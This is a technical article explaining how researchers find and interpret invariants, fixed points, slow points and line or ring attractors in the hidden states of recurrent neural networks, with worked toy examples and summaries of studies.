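# Learned invariants and internal state structure in recurrent neural networks

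## Recurrent networks, hidden states and what counts as an invariant

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition, translation and the control of industrial plants, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, but nobody specifies what the hidden state should hold. The state often develops a regular structure during training. It may settle at a few particular points, move along a curve or obey some simple rule. Researchers use the word "invariant" for several regularities of this sort, and the support for them ranges from a plot of some recorded runs to a mathematical proof.

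One formula covers every network of the kind:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $F$ is the update map, which is learned in training. The same $F$ applies at every step, and a second function turns $h_t$ into an output. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the state of such a system as the variables that, together with the present input, determine its future without the full past. So the first word of a sentence can affect the output at the twentieth only if $h$ retains some information about the first word through nineteen updates.

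### The main architectures

In the plain recurrent network, $F$ is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function: $h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$. The function $\sigma$ is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Plain networks have trouble learning long dependencies. Training carries an error signal back from late steps to early ones, and each step multiplies the signal by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update map. Over a long sequence, the product tends to vanish or explode.

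Gated networks ease this problem with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to scale how much passes through. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, with the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate for new content, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the forget and input gates. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell's content stays almost unchanged. An LSTM passes both $c_t$ and a gated readout of it to the next step, so its full hidden state is the pair. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only one vector, with the update $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$, a weighted average of the old state and a tanh candidate.

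Linear state-space models update their state without a nonlinearity, using $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, and place the nonlinear parts elsewhere in the network. The matrices stay fixed in S4, an early model of this type, but vary with the current input in its successor, Mamba. Al Mubasher and Awad report that Mamba matched transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, at language modelling up to 3 billion parameters, although pure state-space models lag behind them at copying and retrieving items from their context.

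### A network with a single number for its state

Most of the distinctions that matter already show up in a network with one neuron. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use this one as an illustration:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Positive inputs increase its value and negative inputs decrease it, but never below zero. The value has no upper limit. Here is a run with four inputs.

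| Step | Input $x_t$ | $h_{t-1} + x_t$ | State $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

This table fits both "$h$ is never negative" and "$h$ never exceeds 2". The first statement holds for every possible input, because ReLU has no negative outputs. The second happens to hold for these four inputs, but a fifth input of 5 breaks it. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the update map.

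### Four meanings of "invariant"

In the study of computer programs, an invariant is a relation that is true of every reachable state, meaning every state that some permitted input sequence produces from the starting state. "$h$ is never negative" is an example. The standard way to prove an invariant is to show that it holds at the start and that every update with a permitted input preserves it. A relation that meets both conditions is an inductive invariant, but not every invariant is inductive. Suppose the toy network receives only whole numbers. Then $h$ never equals 0.5, but this invariant is not inductive, because a state of 1.5 satisfies it and an input of −1 takes 1.5 to 0.5. The solution is to prove the stronger claim that $h$ is always a whole number and never negative. Every update preserves this, and it implies that $h$ never equals 0.5.

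Control theorists and mathematicians more often speak of an invariant set, a set of states that the network never leaves once it is inside. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that the box $[-1, 1]^n$ is such a set for a GRU with $n$ state entries. This holds because each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a tanh value. Inside the box, both lie between −1 and 1, so the average does too. They also prove that, with bounded inputs, a state that starts outside the box enters it after finitely many steps. The box is invariant for any weights, trained or random, so this invariance does not come from learning.

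The states that satisfy an inductive invariant form an invariant set that contains the starting state, but an invariant set need not contain the starting state. For example, if the toy network's input is always zero, every non-negative state stays where it is. The set containing only the state 7 is then invariant, even though a network that starts at 0 never reaches 7.

Neuroscientists and linguists tend to use "invariant" for a representation that stays the same while irrelevant inputs vary. An English verb has to agree in number with its subject even when other nouns intervene, so a language model needs to retain the subject's number until the verb. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model does this, using sentences with five words between subject and verb, one of them a noun of the opposite number. They trained a separate probe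 (a small model that reads a quantity off the hidden state) for each position in the sentence, then tested it at all the other positions. In sentences that the LSTM handled correctly, probes trained on the five intervening words worked about equally well at one another's positions, but probes trained on the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The encoding of number was therefore invariant across the intervening words but not across the whole sentence, since it was different at the subject and the verb.

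In the last sense, an invariant is a structure that recurs across separately trained networks. A trivial case is a second toy network, $g_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{t-1} + 2x_t)$, whose state is always twice that of the original. Halving its state at the output makes the two networks' outputs identical. They have the same structure despite their different weights. For real networks, Al Mubasher and Awad describe a finding that networks with widely different weights, trained on the same task, share the same arrangement of fixed points (states that the update map leaves unchanged when the input is held constant).

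A single network can supply candidates for more than one of these meanings of "invariant". Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to find a reward on a virtual track by adding up their own speed over time. The network's state traced a loop that mapped onto position along the track. The loop looked similar with and without a visible cue at the reward, and across networks trained from different random starting weights. No one has proved that either similarity holds for every reachable state.

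### Principal components, probes and interventions

Hidden states commonly have hundreds of entries, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which they vary most. One records many hidden states, computes their covariance matrix and takes its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the variance along each direction. If a few of them account for nearly all of the variance, the recorded states lie close to a low-dimensional affine subspace. To avoid an arbitrary cut-off such as 95%, *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) recommends the participation ratio, usually written $(\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$, which equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $n$ when it spreads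 evenly over $n$ directions.

Most pictures of loops and curves in hidden states come from PCA, which has two weaknesses. The first is that a component can explain little variance and still matter to the network's performance. In the main network that Hawes and Nolan analysed, the sixth component explained only 4.1% of the variance, yet fixing it at a constant value cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%. The second is that PCA can produce smooth curves from noise. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and projected the path onto its own principal components. The projections were smooth cosine waves, and plotting one component against another gave looping Lissajous figures. A network that sums noisy inputs performs something close to a random walk, so this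 problem seems most relevant to the networks in which people look for curves. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) suggests checking for it by computing the components on the first half of the path and projecting the second half onto them. For a pure random walk, the apparent dominance of the first component then largely disappears.

Researchers use a linear probe to look for a quantity they have already chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, though similar classifiers had appeared a year earlier. The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, records its states, labels each state with the quantity of interest, and fits a linear model to predict the label from the state. The network's weights stay fixed. High accuracy on states not used for fitting means that a weighted sum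 of the state's entries is enough to recover the quantity.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that probes can recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, so a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The probe may also have memorised its training labels. Belinkov describes a control task that Hewitt and Liang use to address this. They give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Linear probes tend to score well on this measure and more complex probes badly, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

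However, no baseline can show that a network uses the information a probe reads from its state. If the toy network had a second unit that stored the latest input and fed into nothing, a probe could recover that input perfectly, yet deleting the unit would leave every output unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls such material "leftover" information. An experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, suggests that trained models also carry information they don't need. They trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

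To find out about use, one has to intervene: change the state, let the network run on, and watch the output. Giulianelli and colleagues did this with their LSTM. They paused it just after the subject, nudged the state in the direction that moved the probe's answer towards the correct number, and then resumed. The share of sentences in which the model preferred the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. That is a real effect of the probe's direction on behaviour, but the test set had only 41 ordinary sentences, so the gain comes to three of them. On 369 nonsense variants, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or about eighteen sentences. (The nudge also relied on the correct answer, so this is evidence about mechanism and not a way to build a better model.)

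*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reported the opposite result for a 27-million-parameter model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles by repeatedly refining two state vectors. By the final step, linear probes were about 90% accurate at reading facts such as whether a Sudoku row contained a violation, but removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random directions. The state as a whole did matter, since zeroing one of the two vectors at every step lowered the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3%.

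The model may still use row violations, because if the same information sits in many directions at once, removing a few of them leaves copies behind. Rodrigues and Kang themselves favour the view that the computation spreads across the whole state. Positive results can also mislead, since a researcher can push the network into a state that no permitted input would ever produce. Setting the toy network's state to −1 by hand, for example, would not show how it normally works. When Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at values that normally correspond to the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track; with values from far outside the zone, it never stopped. They also checked that activity under this kind of clamping stayed within the region and range that it normally occupied. This check makes theirs the most convincing of these interventions, because it rules out the explanation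 that the network had simply broken.

### Sampled runs and guarantees

PCA, probes and interventions all start from recorded runs. They find regularities in those runs, but no number of runs can prove that a regularity always holds, since a new run could still refute it. In the toy network, suppose that inputs lie between −3 and 3 and that the network runs for five steps. The state can rise by at most 3 per step, so Jacoby and colleagues conclude that $h_t \le 3t$, which means it never exceeds 15. If a tester ignores the formula and draws inputs uniformly at random, the chance that a run ends above 14 is about one in 930,000. After 100,000 runs, the tester has most likely never seen this happen and may well conclude that "$h$ never exceeds 14", although five inputs of 3 in a row give 15. An adversary would find that sequence at once, and it might also occur on an unusual day in ordinary use.

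Trained networks show the same thing, though less neatly. Hawes and Nolan's agent needed only the first 15 principal components of its state to collect the reward on more than 99% of trials at the range of speeds used in training, but it needed more than 35 under new speed distributions. The third component appeared not to matter until the speeds changed. A summary of the network based only on the training runs, though accurate for them, would have been wrong about the runs with new speeds.

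A guarantee covers every permitted input, including rare ones. Its usefulness depends partly on what it guarantees. The GRU's box is certain to hold, but it gives almost no information about what a particular GRU has learned. Usefulness also depends on which inputs are permitted, which people decide and the weights do not specify. Widening the toy network's input range to include 5 makes the bound of $3t$ fail at the first step, even though the network is unchanged.

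## Fixed points and slow points: finding where the state rests

Besides plotting and probing recorded states, one can search the update map for fixed points. A state at a fixed point stays there as long as the input is constant, which makes fixed points the simplest kind of memory a recurrent network can have.

A network with one unit and no input is enough to show this:

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1})$$

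The equation $h = \tanh(1.5h)$ has three solutions: 0, about 0.859 and about −0.859. The slope of the update map, which at a fixed point equals $1.5(1 - h^2)$, determines whether nearby states move toward that point or away from it. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so each step enlarges a small displacement by about half and the state moves away. At ±0.859 the slope is about 0.39, so each step shrinks a small displacement by about 60%. A state that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55 and ends up at 0.859, while any negative start leads to −0.859. The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting state.

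With an input added, $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, a large enough pulse can flip the bit. A single pulse of 2 takes the state from −0.859 to 0.61, and it then climbs to 0.859 with no further input. A pulse of 1 takes it only to −0.28, and it falls back to −0.859.

### Searching a large network

Nobody can solve the equation by hand for a network with hundreds of units. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation. For an input held at a constant value $x$, they minimise the function

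$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

This is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and small at slow points. (Their networks run in continuous time, where $q$ is half the squared speed. The formula above is the equivalent for networks that update in steps.) The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states that it passes through.
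2. Choose an input value and hold it constant.
3. Starting from each of many recorded states, adjust $h$ to make $q$ smaller. The weights stay as they are.
4. Keep the end points at which $q$ falls below a threshold, and merge duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian $J$ at each remaining point, and find its eigenvalues.

Running the network forward until it stops moving finds only stable points. In the one-unit network, running forward from a state of 0.2 leads to the stable point at 0.859, whereas reducing $q$ from the same starting state leads to the unstable point at 0.

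The eigenvalues describe what happens to small displacements. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$. If the size of $\lambda$ is below 1, the displacement after $t$ steps has shrunk by a factor of $|\lambda|^t = e^{-t/\tau}$, with the time constant

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|}$$

A displacement from the fixed point decays with a time constant of about 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, 9.5 steps for 0.9, and 100 steps for 0.99. So a network that retains information for a hundred steps through this slow decay needs an eigenvalue very close to 1. Displacements grow along directions whose eigenvalues are above 1 in size. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, and a saddle if some are below 1 and others above. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate as it approaches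 or leaves the fixed point.

The choice of threshold is partly subjective. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), a recent study of memory, ranks points by speed instead of using a threshold. It starts from 1,000 sampled states in each of two memory periods, keeps the 100 slowest points, and takes the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each. For a task that lasts a few seconds, the difference between a fixed point and a very slow one may not matter. In one network, Sussillo and Barak found two points with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, where the state moves by less than $10^{-10}$ per unit of time, and acknowledged that these might not be true fixed points.

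### The three-bit memory

Their first large example was a three-bit version of the one-unit memory. Three input lines are silent most of the time but send brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random moments. Each of three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own line, regardless of pulses on the other lines. The network therefore needs eight memories, one for each combination of signs.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 tanh units on the task and ran it through all 24 changes of a single bit. They picked 600 states at random from these runs and minimised $q$ starting from each, with the input at zero. The search found 26 distinct fixed points.

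| Unstable directions | Fixed points | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | One for each memory |
| 1 | 16 | Passages between memories |
| 4 | 2 | No obvious use |

A saddle with one unstable direction draws the state in along 999 directions and sends it out along one, towards a different memory on each side. To find out whether the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak studied the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it went past and settled at the new memory. Like the point at 0 in the one-unit network, the saddle marks the boundary between states that return to the old memory and states that go on to the new one.

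This is good evidence of a mechanism because it comes from changing the input and watching the result, although the paper shows it in detail for only one of the 24 changes. The network also has more saddles than a designer would probably have given it. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, but there are 16 saddles, with more than one between some pairs.

### When a linear model is good enough

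To infer a network's behaviour near a fixed point $h^*$ from its Jacobian $J$, we replace the network with the linear model $F(h^* + \delta) \approx h^* + J\delta$. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) justify this in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* by citing the Hartman–Grobman theorem. If the fixed point is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude exactly 1, the network behaves qualitatively like the linear model close to that point, though the theorem gives no general figure for how close.

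When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the linear model can be wrong even arbitrarily close to the fixed point. The network $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ has slope 1 at 0, so its linear model keeps a state of 0.1 at 0.1 forever, but the real state halves after about 450 steps. This is a problem for studying memory, because a direction that holds a value indefinitely has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Smith and colleagues report that it has not caused much trouble in practice. One likely reason is that training rarely produces an eigenvalue of exactly 1. However, an eigenvalue very near 1 can still make the region where the linear model works very small.

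Slow points need an extra condition, since the state drifts even without a displacement. One step from $h^* + \delta$ changes the state by

$$\underbrace{F(h^*) - h^*}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{(J - I)\,\delta}_{\text{linear part}} + \text{curvature}$$

Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to outweigh both the drift and the curvature. This condition holds in a shell around the slow point, where the displacement is large enough for the linear term to dominate the drift but small enough to keep the curvature minor.

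In some networks, the linear model works surprisingly far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state travelled around. Each fixed point had two unstable directions with a pair of complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary part closely matched the required frequency. Because the state stayed far from the fixed points, they also compared the sizes of the linear and quadratic terms along the loops, and found that the linear term was always at least twice as large.

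### Training a linear model beside the network

A network with several fixed points needs several linear models, and it is not obvious which to use at a given state. The usual choice is the model for the nearest fixed point. When Smith and colleagues ran these models forward for many steps, the errors accumulated until the predicted path diverged from the real one. They could only use the standard method to predict one step at a time, starting from the network's true state each time.

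Their solution is to train a switching linear system together with the recurrent network. At each step, a small additional network takes the linear system's current state $a_{t-1}$ and outputs a nearby point $e_t$, which should be a fixed point or slow point of the recurrent network. The linear system then makes its move around that point:

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + \text{input term}$$

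The Jacobian comes from the recurrent network's own weights. Training minimises four things at once: the task error of the recurrent network, the task error of the linear system, the distance between their two states, and how far the update map moves $e_t$. If this succeeds, every state comes with a point to linearise around, and no separate search for fixed points is needed.

On a three-bit memory task with a 100-unit GRU, the linear system's error over entire trials was much smaller than the standard method's error over single steps. The trained GRU had eight fixed points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. (An eigenvalue of 0.975 corresponds to a memory of about 40 steps.) Smith and colleagues also fitted such a system to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, and the same linear dynamics applied at every step of every trial.

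The drawback of joint training is that it can alter the network one wants to understand. On the memory task, the ordinary GRU had a different arrangement of fixed points, and when Smith and colleagues started joint training from its trained weights, that arrangement changed into the eight-point one. They saw no dramatic change on the monkey data or on a task of adding up one of two noisy signals. Still, anyone analysing a network already in use would need to check for such changes before trusting the linear system as a description of it.

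### Exact solutions in ReLU networks

If the nonlinearity is a ReLU, one can calculate fixed points directly instead of approaching them by minimisation. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, do this for networks of the form

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}) + b$$

Each of the $M$ units is either on (positive) or off. For a given pattern of on and off, the update is linear: $h_t = (A + WD)\,h_{t-1} + b$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. Unless the matrix $I - A - WD$ is singular, this linear map has exactly one fixed point:

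$$h^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1} b$$

The solution is a fixed point of the network only if its signs match the assumed pattern. Otherwise it is "virtual", a fixed point of the linear formula in a region where the formula does not apply. For example, consider the single unit $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}) + 1$. Assuming the unit is off gives $h^* = 2$, which is positive and so contradicts the assumption. Assuming it is on gives $h^* = 2/3$, which is consistent.

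There are $2^M$ patterns, too many to try for a large network. The SCYFI algorithm starts from a random pattern and solves for the fixed point. If the result is virtual, it uses that result's sign pattern as its next guess. It repeats this until it reaches a consistent solution or runs out of attempts, then restarts from another random pattern. The same procedure finds cycles of $k$ steps, which have about $2^{Mk}$ possible combinations of patterns. Apart from rounding error, every point it returns is a real fixed point or part of a real cycle, whereas a point with a small value of $q$ may be neither.

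SCYFI is much faster than trying all patterns. Eisenmann and colleagues found that, in networks with two units, the number of patterns it checked before finding a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length. They also built larger networks with a fixed point at a known place and counted the patterns SCYFI checked before finding it. The count grew roughly with the square of $M$ for weight matrices like those of trained networks, and far more slowly for small weights. Unusually large weights made the search harder.

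Nobody has shown that the search finds every fixed point. Eisenmann and colleagues' proof that it is fast covers only special families of weights, and in one of these families the network has only one fixed point. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) describes the search as running in polynomial time, which is more than they proved. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) more accurately describes it as a heuristic that takes linear time under some conditions.

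With enough random restarts, SCYFI will eventually try every pattern, but going through the patterns one by one is a better way to get a complete list of the fixed points. For 20 units, there are only about a million patterns, while a 99% chance of starting from any one particular pattern takes about 4.8 million restarts. Going through every pattern is feasible for 20 units but not for 100.

### Missed points, unused points and changing inputs

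Minimising $q$ from visited states is not guaranteed to find every fixed point either, and it missed some in the three-bit memory. In a network of that type, where tanh limits how strongly the units can drive one another, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem from topology implies that fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, barring borderline cases with a zero eigenvalue. The one-unit memory fits this, with two stable points and one unstable point. Of the 26 points found in the three-bit memory, 10 have an even number and 16 an odd number, so at least seven more must exist. Sussillo and Barak do not discuss this. The missing points probably lie away from the states that the network visits during the task, in which case the account of how it switches memories still holds.

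The search also returns points that the network may never use, such as the two with four unstable directions and, in the sine-wave network, a second fixed point outside the loop for each of the four slowest frequencies. A list of fixed points doesn't show which ones the network uses, so the experiment with graded pulses was necessary.

A harder problem is that fixed points depend on the input. The 51 fixed points of the sine-wave network exist only while their inputs are present. In the one-unit memory, a constant input of 0.21 removes the two lower fixed points, even though a pulse of 1 fails to flip the bit. Where they used to be, there is now a slow point, which Sussillo and Barak would call a "ghost". The state moves slowly past it and changes sign after nearly 80 steps.

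The bit is provably safe for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. From any state of 0.6 or more, the next state is at least $\tanh(0.9 - 0.2) \approx 0.604$, so "$h$ is at least 0.6" is an inductive invariant for a network that starts there. Listing the fixed points at zero input would not have revealed this limit on the inputs. Such a list is even less informative for a network that reads text, because the input changes with every word and the state may not settle before the next one arrives.

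Finally, a network can compute through transient states, without settling at a fixed point. For example, in a chain of ten units, the first can copy the input while each of the others copies the previous value of the unit before it. With the input at zero, the only fixed point is the state of all zeros, and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is 0. The network retains each input for ten steps, even though the time constants computed from these eigenvalues imply that it has no memory.

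Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, and found that it stored the two values on a sheet of slow points. They then replaced the network with 2,000 linear models, one per slow point, which reproduced fairly well how the state settled after a pulse. They still ran the full network during the one-second pulse itself. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) separates the linear regions that a ReLU network's runs visit into those with a fixed point and those without, and tests which regions can be merged while keeping the chosen fixed points. A smaller network that passes this test keeps those fixed points, but its state may take a different route between them.

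## Storing a continuous quantity: line and ring attractors

The eight stable points of the three-bit memory can store one of eight alternatives, but not a quantity such as 0.37. To store any value in a range, a network needs a resting place for each one. Two numbers with the following updates are enough:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1}$$

Without input, $a$ keeps its value while $b$ halves at every step, so every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point. These fixed points form a line attractor, a line that all other states approach. An input of 0.3 moves the state 0.3 along the line, where it stays until the next input, so the position on the line is a running total of the inputs. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 across it.

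An angle needs a ring because 359° is next to 0°, whereas the two ends of a line are far apart. For example, a state in the plane with radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ could follow $\dot r = r(1 - r)$ and $\dot\theta = 0$, where the dot means the rate of change over time. The radius settles at 1 from any positive start and the angle never changes, so every point on the circle of radius 1 is a fixed point. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "continuous attractor" for lines, rings and higher-dimensional versions of them. Every state on such an attractor is a fixed point, and nearby states return to the attractor. Neuroscientists use ring attractors to model how a fly tracks the direction it is facing.

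### Counting positive and negative words

The best-known example in a language task comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of network to classify text as positive or negative: LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and update gate networks, which have a simpler gated design. They trained each kind separately on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

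Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied a recurrent network that scores the sentiment of reviews. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the network's hidden states. With the input at zero, a search from typical states found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the readout weights, which turn the final state into a sentiment score, so moving along the curve changes the score. When the network started from states it had visited and received no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

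They then linearised the network around these points to see how words move the state. If $J$ is the Jacobian and $J_{in}$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, a word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

$$J^k J_{in}\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a^\top J_{in}\,x)$$

The vector $J_{in}x$ is the word's immediate push on the state. Its product with the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ gives the part of the push that goes into mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ gives the share of that part that remains after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives its direction in the final state. For the slowest mode, $r_a$ pointed along the line of fixed points. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along this line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved the state.

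The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has 175 words, so by the end of one, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's effect on it, and the next two retain about 17%.

On this account, the network mostly counts positive and negative words and ignores their order. A bag-of-words model, which does only that, gets similar results. It scored 93.4% on Yelp, 1.7 to 2.5 points below the three gated networks, and beat all four networks on IMDB. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks also have some mechanism for phrases like "not bad", but these networks clearly outperformed the bag-of-words model only on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later found such a mechanism, in which a modifier word moves the state into an additional subspace.

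The linearised model was much less successful as a copy of the network. Its error was around 10% for a single step. This error built up over many steps, as Smith and colleagues also found with such models. It classified whole reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the reviews came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the linearised model's poor accuracy isn't due to the task needing nonlinear dynamics. The line attractor explains what the LSTM stores, but the linearised model can't predict the LSTM's output on a given review. The plain network trained on Yelp was an exception to the general pattern because it had an unstable oscillation.

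### More than two classes

With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks sorting texts into $N$ separate categories develop a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. $N - 1$ dimensions are enough because only the differences between scores matter. With three categories, adding 5 to every score leaves the winner unchanged, so the network needs to store only two quantities.

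They showed this first with an artificial language that has one "evidence" word per category and one neutral word. The correct category is the one whose word occurs most often. With three categories, more than 97% of the variance in the hidden state lay in two dimensions, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards its own corner by about the same amount, wherever the state was. Networks trained on news articles produced a less regular triangle, in which "football" pushed the state towards the Sports corner. In both cases, a triangular sheet of slow points lay close to the states, and only two modes at each point lasted as long as a typical document.

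The shape also depends on how the categories relate to one another. Ratings from one to five stars gave a two-dimensional plane instead of a four-dimensional shape. When a text could have several labels at once, the slow points resembled a hypercube, presumably because each label then needs its own score. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurs in each category. The number also depends on training, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced it.

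Not every text classifier develops a continuum. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to recognise seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, such as playing music or rating a book. The simplex rule predicts six dimensions, but many of their networks needed fewer. Searching from more than 25,000 recorded states, they found a few separate stable points and saddles. One 16-unit GRU had three stable points for the seven kinds of request. If the search found them all, this GRU could not keep the seven apart indefinitely without input. It can still classify the requests because it answers at the last word, when the states for the seven kinds still form distinct clusters. The requests are short, often under ten words, which may be why the networks did not learn a long-lasting running total,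 but Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not test this.

They also trained a GRU on questions about air travel, 74% of which belong to one category. The network was 93.7% accurate overall, but its states for most rare categories merged into a single region. The training set had six questions about meals, and the network got all six meal questions in the test set wrong.

### How a small change in the weights destroys a line

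The slowest mode of the sentiment LSTM had an eigenvalue of about 0.999, not exactly 1, and almost any change in the weights would move an eigenvalue off 1. Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of two units in continuous time:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU function. Each unit inhibits the other with a weight of −1 and receives a constant input of 1. As long as both ReLU terms are positive, the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$ follow

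$$\dot s = 2 - 2s, \qquad \dot d = 0$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ converges to 1 and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ stays constant, so every state on the segment $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are −2 across the segment and 0 along it. In continuous time, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ multiplies a displacement by $e^{\lambda t}$, so an eigenvalue of 0 leaves the displacement unchanged, as an eigenvalue of 1 does in networks that update in steps.

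If both weights change from −1 to $-(1 + \delta)$, the equations become

$$\dot s = 2 - (2 + \delta)s, \qquad \dot d = \delta d$$

The zero eigenvalue is now $\delta$. When $\delta$ is negative, the difference shrinks towards 0 and the state ends up at the midpoint wherever it starts. When $\delta$ is positive, the difference grows until the state reaches (1, 0) or (0, 1). For $\delta = \pm 0.01$, the time constant of this drift is 100. The table shows how a stored difference of 0.6 changes over time when the state starts on the segment or on the slightly shifted line that replaces it.

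| $\delta$ | $d$ after 10 time units | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| +0.01 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

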